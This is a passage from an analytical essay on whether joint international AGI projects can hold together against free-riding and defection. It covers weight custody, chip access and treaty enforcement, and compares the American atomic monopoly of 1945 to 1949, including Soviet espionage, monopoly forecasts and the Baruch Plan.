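When a member leaves also matters, because it can't recover what it has already paid. Suppose its total cost of 1 is spread evenly over the life of the project. Halfway through, it can save only 0.5 by leaving, so it would need to copy more than 87.5% of the benefits, which requires a lag below 1.6 months. Three quarters of the way through, it would need a lag below about 0.8 months. A member is therefore less likely to leave a nearly finished project to save money. If it does leave that late, the more likely reason is that it hopes to complete AGI first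 and keep it.

Intelsat, the satellite organization on which Forethought bases its draft, lost its dominance slowly. According to Forethought, it began to compete with domestic systems in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s. It was privatized in 2001. Its members had decades to adapt, but if AGI developed as fast as some forecasters expect, a former member of a joint AGI project could become a serious competitor within months.

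### Different temptations for leaders and followers

A single member will rarely be equally tempted to race for AGI alone and to copy the project instead of paying for it. The United States could hope to win a race, so it has to consider how long it could keep a solo AGI to itself. Canada or the Netherlands could not win, so their alternative to paying is mostly copying. The project is therefore stable only if others could catch up quickly with an American solo program, while a middle power that left would take a long time to catch up with the project.

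These two conditions can both hold because they involve different followers. China might copy an American program within months, while a middle power with fewer spies and chips might need much longer to copy the joint project. The state best placed to free-ride may well be one that was never a member. Its copying would still reduce the members' advantage, but it would not show that the members could free-ride too.

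Middle powers could also leave together. Belfield describes a possible project without the United States that would combine the chip supply chain of the Netherlands and East Asia, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. Even if this project never caught up, it could slow an American program by withholding these resources. He calls it very much a second-best option for the allies, partly because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American protection against China. But the threat of leaving might help the allies bargain for a larger role in a joint project.

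A model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* shows how unequal starting positions affect an agreement between two blocs. If both keep the agreement, each gets 1. If one breaks it, the other soon follows, and they race. With probability D the race ends in a catastrophe that leaves both with 0. Otherwise the winner gets V and the loser gets 0. If the bloc that defects first wins the race with probability q, it has no reason to defect as long as

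V(1 − D)q < 1

In the report's example, V is 1.5 and D is 10%, so the agreement holds if q is below 0.74. If the other bloc detects a violation quickly, q should be close to 0.5. The limit depends heavily on how much a state values winning. If V is 2, it falls to 0.56, though a one-in-three chance of catastrophe would raise it to about 0.75.

The same calculation applies to a state deciding whether to join. A leader with an 80% chance of winning the race expects 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.08 outside the agreement, slightly more than the 1 it gets inside. The lagging bloc expects only 0.27 outside, so it could offer the leader an extra 0.1 and still be far better off than in a race. In a joint project, the concession might be a larger share of the votes or profits, such as the 52% that Forethought would give the United States.

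The model has no copying, since the loser gets nothing. Giving the winner 1 + 0.5k and the loser 1 − k adds copying and keeps the original payoffs when k is 1. With a seven-month lag and a conversion time of a year, the agreement then holds if q is below about 0.83. With a three-month lag, even a bloc that is certain to win does slightly better by keeping the agreement. This supports the argument that short lags discourage racing. But the agreement ends as soon as one bloc breaks it, so there is no continuing project for a defector to free-ride on.

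### Access without a copy of the weights

Belfield suggests two ways a joint project can give its members the use of AGI without giving each of them the model. The project can keep the weights and have users in member states send it questions over the internet. Or it can transfer the weights to licensed companies or public agencies in each country, which can adapt the model and offer access to others.

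Central access leaves fewer copies to steal, while local copies can answer faster and give members more independence. Belfield compares the licensed organizations to nuclear power stations supplied with fuel by a central enrichment plant, and he would monitor them for unauthorized copying and dangerous retraining. The comparison is imperfect because stealing a model leaves the original intact, so an inspector can't detect the theft by measuring what is left, as they could with uranium.

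Central access also gives power to whoever runs the center. Belfield would put the computing clusters in the United States, protected by its national security agencies, and he expects the US government to make the final decisions after consulting its partners. That would make it hard for an ally to leave with a copy, but easy for the United States to cut its allies off, as it did to Britain in 1946. Allies that expected this might hold back their best researchers or keep their own programs.

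Forethought's draft tries to prevent such a takeover by splitting custody among the nine founders. A standard technique can divide a decryption key into nine pieces so that any six recover it and any five reveal nothing. If each piece had an independent 5% chance of being stolen in a year, a thief would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting six. If each founder held a complete copy at the same risk, the chance of at least one being stolen would be 37%.

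But splitting the key protects the model only while it is stored. To run the model, a data center has to decrypt the weights or use chips that decrypt them internally. A state that controlled the building could try to take the weights then. Security built into the chips would make this harder, though the report on hardware guarantees warns that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a model.

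Belfield's arrangement therefore does more to stop followers from leaving with a copy, while Forethought's does more to stop the United States from doing so. A US departure would be more dangerous because the United States is the member most able to win alone, but it would first have to agree to the restrictions.

### Reserving chips and later models

The most useful benefits to reserve for members may be ones that nobody can copy. Forethought's draft gives member countries the right to buy the most advanced chips, and does not list that right for other countries. In Belfield's plan, the project would have first access to each new generation of chips, and could later sell or transfer the older ones to licensed organizations in member states. A state that left could steal a model, but not the chips to run it on a large scale.

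In the earlier illustration, suppose access to chips is worth an extra 0.5 to members, and a state that leaves loses it. Staying is then worth 3.5. This has the same effect as halving the burden of membership, so staying is best for lags of 1.6 to 16.6 months. The United States would lose less by leaving than other members would, because its companies design most of these chips, but it relies on Taiwanese factories to make them, and those factories rely on Dutch machines.

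A project can also release benefits in stages. Belfield proposes starting with a pilot project, after which members would decide every year or two whether to pay for a larger cluster and a new model. No state would have to commit to the full cost at the start, and a state that left would lose access to the next model as well as the current one. But each decision would also give members another chance to leave.

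In Forethought's draft, outsiders that stop training frontier models and do not attack members would share 10% of the project's equity, on top of their cheap, restricted access to its AI. Half of this equity would be divided equally and half by population. If 195 countries qualified, one with 0.5% of the world's population would get about 0.05%. Founders other than the United States would get an average of about 1.9% each, nearly 40 times as much, but would have to invest for it. A member could therefore leave, break no rules and still get part of the benefit.

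This kind of free-riding may be worth accepting, because a former member that uses restricted access and trains no frontier models costs the project some money, while one that steals the weights might start a race. But if the access offered were too generous, too few states would be willing to pay.

Forethought proposes ending AI-related trade with countries that break these rules. Carraro and Siniscalco warn that such threats are hard to make credible, because the countries imposing sanctions may lose from them too. Credibility is especially hard to achieve against a member as large as the United States, since its former partners would lose trade with the world's biggest AI industry.

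Chips could enforce the rules more directly. The report on hardware guarantees describes chips that need regular software updates approved by several states, and that stop working or accept only limited tasks when the approval expires. A state that left the project could then lose the use of its newest chips. But a state that had secretly found a way around the restrictions could disable its rivals' chips by refusing to approve updates. To prevent this, the report discusses letting a fraction of the approvers extend approval of the existing software.

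Research secrets are harder to restrict than models or chips, because the people who build AGI have to know how it works. In a correction to their article, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1990) add that spillovers are higher between members of a research agreement than to outsiders, and can be complete when members share a laboratory. They also expect basic research to leak more than work on specific applications. A joint project could share its basic research widely and limit the details of its final training runs to a small team drawn from several states. This would slow a member that left, but it would also give up some of the sharing that made the joint project more efficient than separate ones.

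## The American atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The closest historical case to a solo AGI program is the period when only the United States had atomic bombs. It began with the first test, in New Mexico on July 16, 1945, and ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb on August 29, 1949. In those four years American officials argued about how soon rivals would catch up, offered to put atomic energy under international control, and shut out Britain, their main wartime partner.

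### The case for sharing a short-lived lead

In June 1945, before the first atomic bomb test, a committee of scientists at the Manhattan Project's Chicago laboratory told the US government that secrecy could protect its lead for no more than a few years (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945, *The Franck Report*). The committee argued that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power by 1940, and that the project's own scientists would scatter to universities after the war. It also argued that buying up the world's uranium wouldn't work, since the Soviet Union covered a fifth of the world's land and probably had large deposits of its own. The committee thought rivals might need three or four years to overcome the American head start, and eight to ten to draw level if the US kept working intensively in the field.

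They concluded that the United States needed an international agreement to prevent a nuclear arms race. Having more bombs than a rival would not make the country safe, because the rival might strike first if it feared being outgunned. They thought every great power would want such an agreement and that only a lack of trust could prevent one. They advised against dropping the bomb on Japan without warning because that would make other countries less willing to trust American promises. According to Arms Control Wonk (2011), these recommendations did not persuade the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, or his advisers.

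If an agreement proved impossible, the committee advised the United States instead to hide the bomb for as long as it could, so that its rivals would start late and work without knowing that a bomb was possible. A state that expected to race for AGI could keep its first success secret for the same reason.

Nine months later, five consultants to the State Department, including Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, turned the argument into a plan. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and every plant capable of making material for bombs. It is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after the chairmen of the two groups behind it.

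The consultants admitted that their plan would probably end the American monopoly sooner. But they expected the situation to change profoundly within five to 20 years anyway, so the United States would be giving up a temporary advantage in return for lasting protection against surprise attack. The officials who forwarded the plan estimated that the first disclosures might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five, though they seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could work that fast.

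### How long people expected the monopoly to last

One of those officials was General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, who expected a much longer lead. In *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945), he had written that the country would be much safer if it stayed ahead in atomic weapons. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, traces how his forecasts and other people's changed. The table compares some of them with what happened, and adds the CIA's forecasts:

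| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of the first Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Franck's committee | June 1945 | 1948 or 1949 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 1951 |
| Groves | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 |
| CIA | August 1949 | Mid-1953 |
| Actual date | | August 1949 |

The date for Franck's committee assumes that overcoming the head start meant building a first bomb. Gordin warns that forecasters often left the milestone unclear. "Five years" could mean five years to a working reactor, a first test or a usable stockpile, and people who said it in 1945 were still saying it in 1948.

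Gordin also found that people with more access to secret information tended to expect a longer monopoly. Groves knew that the United States and its partners had bought most of the uranium then available. In *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman* (Groves, 1945), he put their share of current output at 97%. He thought the Soviet Union probably could not exploit its own poor deposits unless it completely disregarded the cost.

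According to Gordin, Groves was right that obtaining uranium and building up industry would slow the Soviet program more than the physics would, but he did not foresee how much Stalin would make an impoverished population sacrifice for it.

The CIA made a similar mistake despite evidence that should have corrected it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) describes reports from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in East Germany. By early 1947 the plant was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons a month of very pure calcium, which is used to extract uranium from its ore. The whole United States produced three to five tons a year. With these shipments, the Soviet Union could have been making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month, but the analysts trusted prewar geological surveys, which suggested it did not have enough ore. Five days before the Soviet test, the CIA still gave mid-1953 as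 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

American chip restrictions could mislead a government in the same way. Officials who know how tight the restrictions are may overestimate their effect, particularly if they assume a rival will spend no more to get around them than they would themselves.

How long the United States expected its monopoly to last also affected how much it was willing to concede. Time reported that Groves told a Senate committee the country should keep making bombs until there was a workable international policy, with inspectors free to go anywhere in the world. A government that expects its lead to last four years rather than 20 has more reason to accept weaker terms.

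### How the Soviet Union caught up

Soviet scientists made a good start on their own. In *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), Holloway, the leading historian of the Soviet bomb, says that two Soviet physicists had calculated by 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. The German invasion that June largely stopped their work. That autumn, a British official spying for Moscow passed on a secret British report that a bomb was feasible, but Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. The project restarted on a small scale in 1942 and probably still had no more than about 1,000 people in early 1945.

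The bombing of Hiroshima led Stalin to give the Soviet bomb program higher priority. Two weeks after the bombing, on August 20, 1945, he set up a special committee to build a bomb as fast as possible, and he later told the program's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense. By 1951 the program employed more than 600,000 people. About half of them mined or searched for uranium, mostly in Eastern Europe.

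Spies gave the Soviet Union perhaps 10,000 typed pages of information, according to one Soviet estimate cited in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord 2022). The most valuable source was Klaus Fuchs, who worked at Los Alamos as part of the British team. He explained a problem with plutonium that Soviet scientists had not discovered because they had no samples to test. He also described in detail the plutonium bomb, which uses conventional explosives to crush a ball of plutonium until it detonates. David Greenglass, an American machinist at Los Alamos, described the molds that shaped those explosives. The first Soviet bomb closely followed the American design.

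Estimates of how much time all this saved vary:

| Estimate | Time saved |
|---|---|
| US Congress's atomic energy committee, 1951 | At least 18 months |
| Ord, 2022 | One to two years |
| Holloway, 1994 | Two to three years |
| A recent estimate, for Fuchs alone | Six months to two years |

The first figure comes from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), which covers four scientists and technicians known or presumed to have helped Moscow. Holloway's follows from his judgment that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without spies, as reported in *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), Carnegie Quarterly's review of his book. The last comes from History Today's *Catching Fuchs*. All of these figures are informed guesses, because nobody can observe how the program would have gone without spies, but they all imply that espionage shortened the monopoly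 by less than half.

Spies mainly saved the Soviet program from false starts. The United States had built plants for three ways of separating the type of uranium a bomb needs, but after the war it relied almost entirely on one, which Fuchs had worked on. The Soviets still had to make that method work, and their plants produced no highly enriched uranium until 1951.

Stolen uranium may have helped the Soviet bomb project almost as much as stolen designs. In 1945 Soviet scientists found about 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, and Kurchatov thought it brought their first experimental reactor forward by a year.

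The Soviet Union also got help without spying. Three days after bombing Nagasaki, the American government published an official account of the project, hoping to make clear what its scientists could and could not discuss. The first edition included a sentence about a fault that can shut down a reactor, and the second left it out. According to Ord, Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important. The bombing of Hiroshima had already settled the largest uncertainty, whether a bomb would work at all, which Steury calls an incalculable advantage.

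Even so, the Soviet crash program took four years, slightly longer than the three and a half that Gordin gives for the American one. He adds that no country since has built a bomb faster than the Manhattan Project did. The manufacturing firms that Mansfield and his colleagues studied usually imitated a product faster than the innovator had developed it, but the Soviet Union had to build an industry from nothing in a ruined country.

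### What the monopoly was worth

For most of the four years, the United States had too few bombs to defeat the Soviet Union. Carnegie Quarterly gives the totals as nine in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 56 in 1948. Moscow knew from Fuchs that the number was small. The bombs would also have been difficult to deliver. Only a few dozen specially modified bombers could carry them in 1948, and these would have needed bases near Soviet territory. Franck's committee had warned in 1945 that aircraft would struggle against an enemy whose industry was spread over a vast area.

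American leaders also had no clear strategy for winning concessions with the monopoly, according to Carnegie Quarterly, although some hoped the bomb would serve as a "master card" in negotiations over Eastern Europe. The public was tired of war and the army was sending its soldiers home. Destroying Soviet cities to prevent a future threat would have meant starting another world war against a recent ally.

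Stalin expected the United States to use its monopoly to make threats, and he decided to show that they would not work. Holloway describes two Soviet priorities, building a bomb quickly and denying the United States any diplomatic benefit in the meantime. Soviet negotiators therefore took a harder line over Berlin and Eastern Europe than they might have otherwise. In 1948, still without a bomb, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The monopoly may have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but Holloway thinks Stalin did not want a war in those years, so he might not have attacked even without it.

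A later Russian study, described in an Atomic Heritage Foundation interview, gives some idea of how long the United States would have needed to turn its lead into dominance. It found that about 1,000 American atomic bombs would not have been enough to win a war against the Soviet Union even in 1953. By 1957, according to the study, the United States had perhaps 5,000 weapons, including hydrogen bombs, and could have turned Soviet territory into a radioactive desert.

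That suggests a conversion time of about 12 years from 1945. With the formula from the section on payoffs, the actual four-year lag gives a surviving share of 0.29. Holloway estimated that the lag would have been six or seven years without spies, which gives a share of 0.39 to 0.44. Groves forecast a lag of 15 to 20 years, which gives a share of 0.71 to 0.81. By this rough measure, someone who believed Groves would have expected a prize well over twice as large as the United States could have had.

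The United States kept a large advantage after losing its atomic monopoly, since the Soviet stockpile in the 1950s was probably about a tenth the size of the American one. The formula is therefore too simple in counting the lead as over once the follower has its first bomb. A follower that copied an AGI but had far fewer chips would be in a similar position to the Soviet Union.

### Britain and the end of the wartime partnership

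The Manhattan Project began as almost a joint project. In 1941 British scientists gave the Americans a report showing that a bomb could be made with a small amount of uranium. They also corrected a basic error in the American approach, which according to Ord had gone unnoticed for two years. Under the Quebec agreement of 1943, Britain sent scientists to the United States to work on the project. As late as March 1946, Barnard and colleagues described the American monopoly as partly shared with Britain and Canada, which had some of the uranium, theory and know-how but none of the weapons.

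Congress ended the partnership with the McMahon Act, which President Truman signed in August 1946. The act put atomic energy under civilian control and made it a crime to share atomic secrets with any foreign country, including Britain. Most members of Congress did not know about the secret Quebec agreement. They knew a spy had been at work among their allies because earlier that year police had arrested Allan Nunn May, a British physicist who had worked in Canada.

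The United States shut Britain out to protect its secrets and control its own program, not to gain power over Britain. With the bomb finished, it also no longer needed British help. The prospect of Britain catching up did little to weaken these motives. Short lags would therefore do little to stop a member from leaving a joint project because it distrusts its partners' security.

The exclusion also came too late to protect the main secrets. Fuchs had given Moscow the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945. He left Los Alamos in 1946 for Britain's atomic laboratory and kept sending Moscow information from there.

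Britain decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested it in October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union. Franck and colleagues had written that British scientists knew the basic science as well as the Americans did, but not particular engineering processes. Britain was still slower than the Soviet Union, which had to rely on spies, because Britain started later and could not spend as much.

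Britain's experience is a warning for the partners of a state that leaves a joint AGI project. The partners would know how the shared model worked, but without enough chips they might still fall years behind. If they kept a copy of the model, as Forethought's draft treaty intends, they would be better off than Britain, which had neither bombs nor the plants to make them. In 1958, a year after Britain tested a hydrogen bomb, the United States, which by then had less to lose, agreed to share nuclear secrets with it again.

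### Why the Baruch Plan failed

In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a version of the consultants' plan. He added punishments for countries that broke the rules, and no country could veto those punishments. The United States would give up its bombs only once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones first, then setting up controls later. Neither side accepted the other's order of steps, and the plan failed.

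The order of the steps mattered because each side would have been exposed at a different stage. Barnard and colleagues wanted the new authority to start by taking control of uranium everywhere, which required geological surveys and access to mines. The Soviet Union would have had to open its territory and give up its scarcest material while the United States still had bombs. Barnard and colleagues assured American readers that if the plan collapsed partway, the bomb plants would still be on American soil. This gave Stalin as good a reason to reject the plan as it gave Congress to support it.

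A short lag also made international control more attractive to the United States, which would soon lose its monopoly anyway, but less attractive to the Soviet Union, which would be giving up a bomb it expected to have soon. Kurchatov first planned to have a bomb in 1947, so Stalin may have expected to wait only a year or so when Baruch presented the plan. An outsider that would rather copy a joint project than join it poses a similar problem.

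Holloway doubts that better diplomacy would have changed Stalin's mind. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had urged Western leaders to tell Stalin about the bomb before using it, hoping that a common danger would lead to cooperation. Holloway was sympathetic to this view when he began his research, but he became convinced that Stalin would have wanted his own bomb regardless. Stalin saw the American monopoly as the danger, rather than the bomb itself, and a Soviet bomb was the obvious remedy. Holloway still thinks that telling him might have reduced some of the distrust. Between Hiroshima and June 1946, the American and Soviet governments did not discuss what the bomb meant for them.

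In the earlier two-member illustration, with a surviving share of 0.29, cooperating is the better choice only for a government that is at least 58% sure its partner will cooperate too. The illustration treats the two sides as equals, which they were not, but probably neither government was that sure of the other. Groves's forecast implies a share of 0.71 or more, and at that level cooperating would not have been the better choice however much the two governments trusted each other.

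The failure of the Baruch Plan is therefore evidence against relying on short lags to bring rivals together. It is weaker evidence about whether short lags can keep an existing joint project together, because the United States and the Soviet Union had never collaborated on atomic technology and so had no working arrangements to lose.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

The atomic case has several close parallels in AI. Followers learned from spies, from published work and from the leader's success. The leader tried to hold them back by controlling a scarce material, and the people who knew most about that control overestimated how long it would work. Ord thinks spying would still be effective today, and estimates that even a group with security as strong as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas within about two months to two years.

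Secrecy could also reveal an AI program. In 1940, Soviet scientists noticed that the names of leading physicists had stopped appearing in journals, and realized that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. If a country's best AI researchers suddenly stopped publishing and changing jobs, its rivals could similarly conclude that it had a secret AI program.

The largest difference between the atomic bomb and AGI is what a spy can steal. Fuchs could give the Soviet Union the design of a bomb, but it still needed hundreds of thousands of workers to build one. Model weights are the finished product, so a thief with enough chips could cut a lag of years to weeks. The 18 months or more that atomic spies saved is therefore a better guide to the theft of research secrets than to the theft of weights.

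Private companies also do most of the work in AI, whereas the American government owned the atomic project and sold none of its products. Companies compete for staff and sell access to their models, which gives followers more to learn from. But a government that took over its companies' research could limit what followers could learn, as the United States tried to do with atomic research in 1946.

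AI improves much faster than atomic weapons did. The Soviet Union could end the American monopoly in 1949 by matching a four-year-old design, because a copy of the 1945 bomb was still a devastating weapon. A four-year-old AI model would be nearly useless against a current one. A leader in AI could also use its best model to build a better one and move further ahead, whereas the bomb did not help anyone design the next bomb.

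The Soviet Union was four years behind the United States in testing an atomic bomb, but only nine months to three years behind in testing a hydrogen bomb, depending on which Soviet test is counted. Truman announced a hydrogen bomb program on January 31, 1950, and Stalin signed orders for a Soviet one around February 24. The United States tested its first hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a weaker design nine months later and a fully comparable one in November 1955. Holloway thinks Soviet scientists worked out the crucial idea themselves.

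American aircraft collected radioactive dust from the Soviet test within days, which is how the United States learned that its monopoly had ended. Truman told the public less than a month after the explosion. A copied AI model leaves no such trace, so a state could keep acting as though it alone had AGI long after a rival had it too.

Exploiting an atomic monopoly meant threatening to kill huge numbers of people, which American leaders were reluctant to do in peacetime. A state with AGI could use it to break into a rival's networks or speed up its own weapons research without killing anyone or even revealing what it had done. American restraint from 1945 to 1949 may therefore be weak evidence of how a government with a lead in AI would behave.
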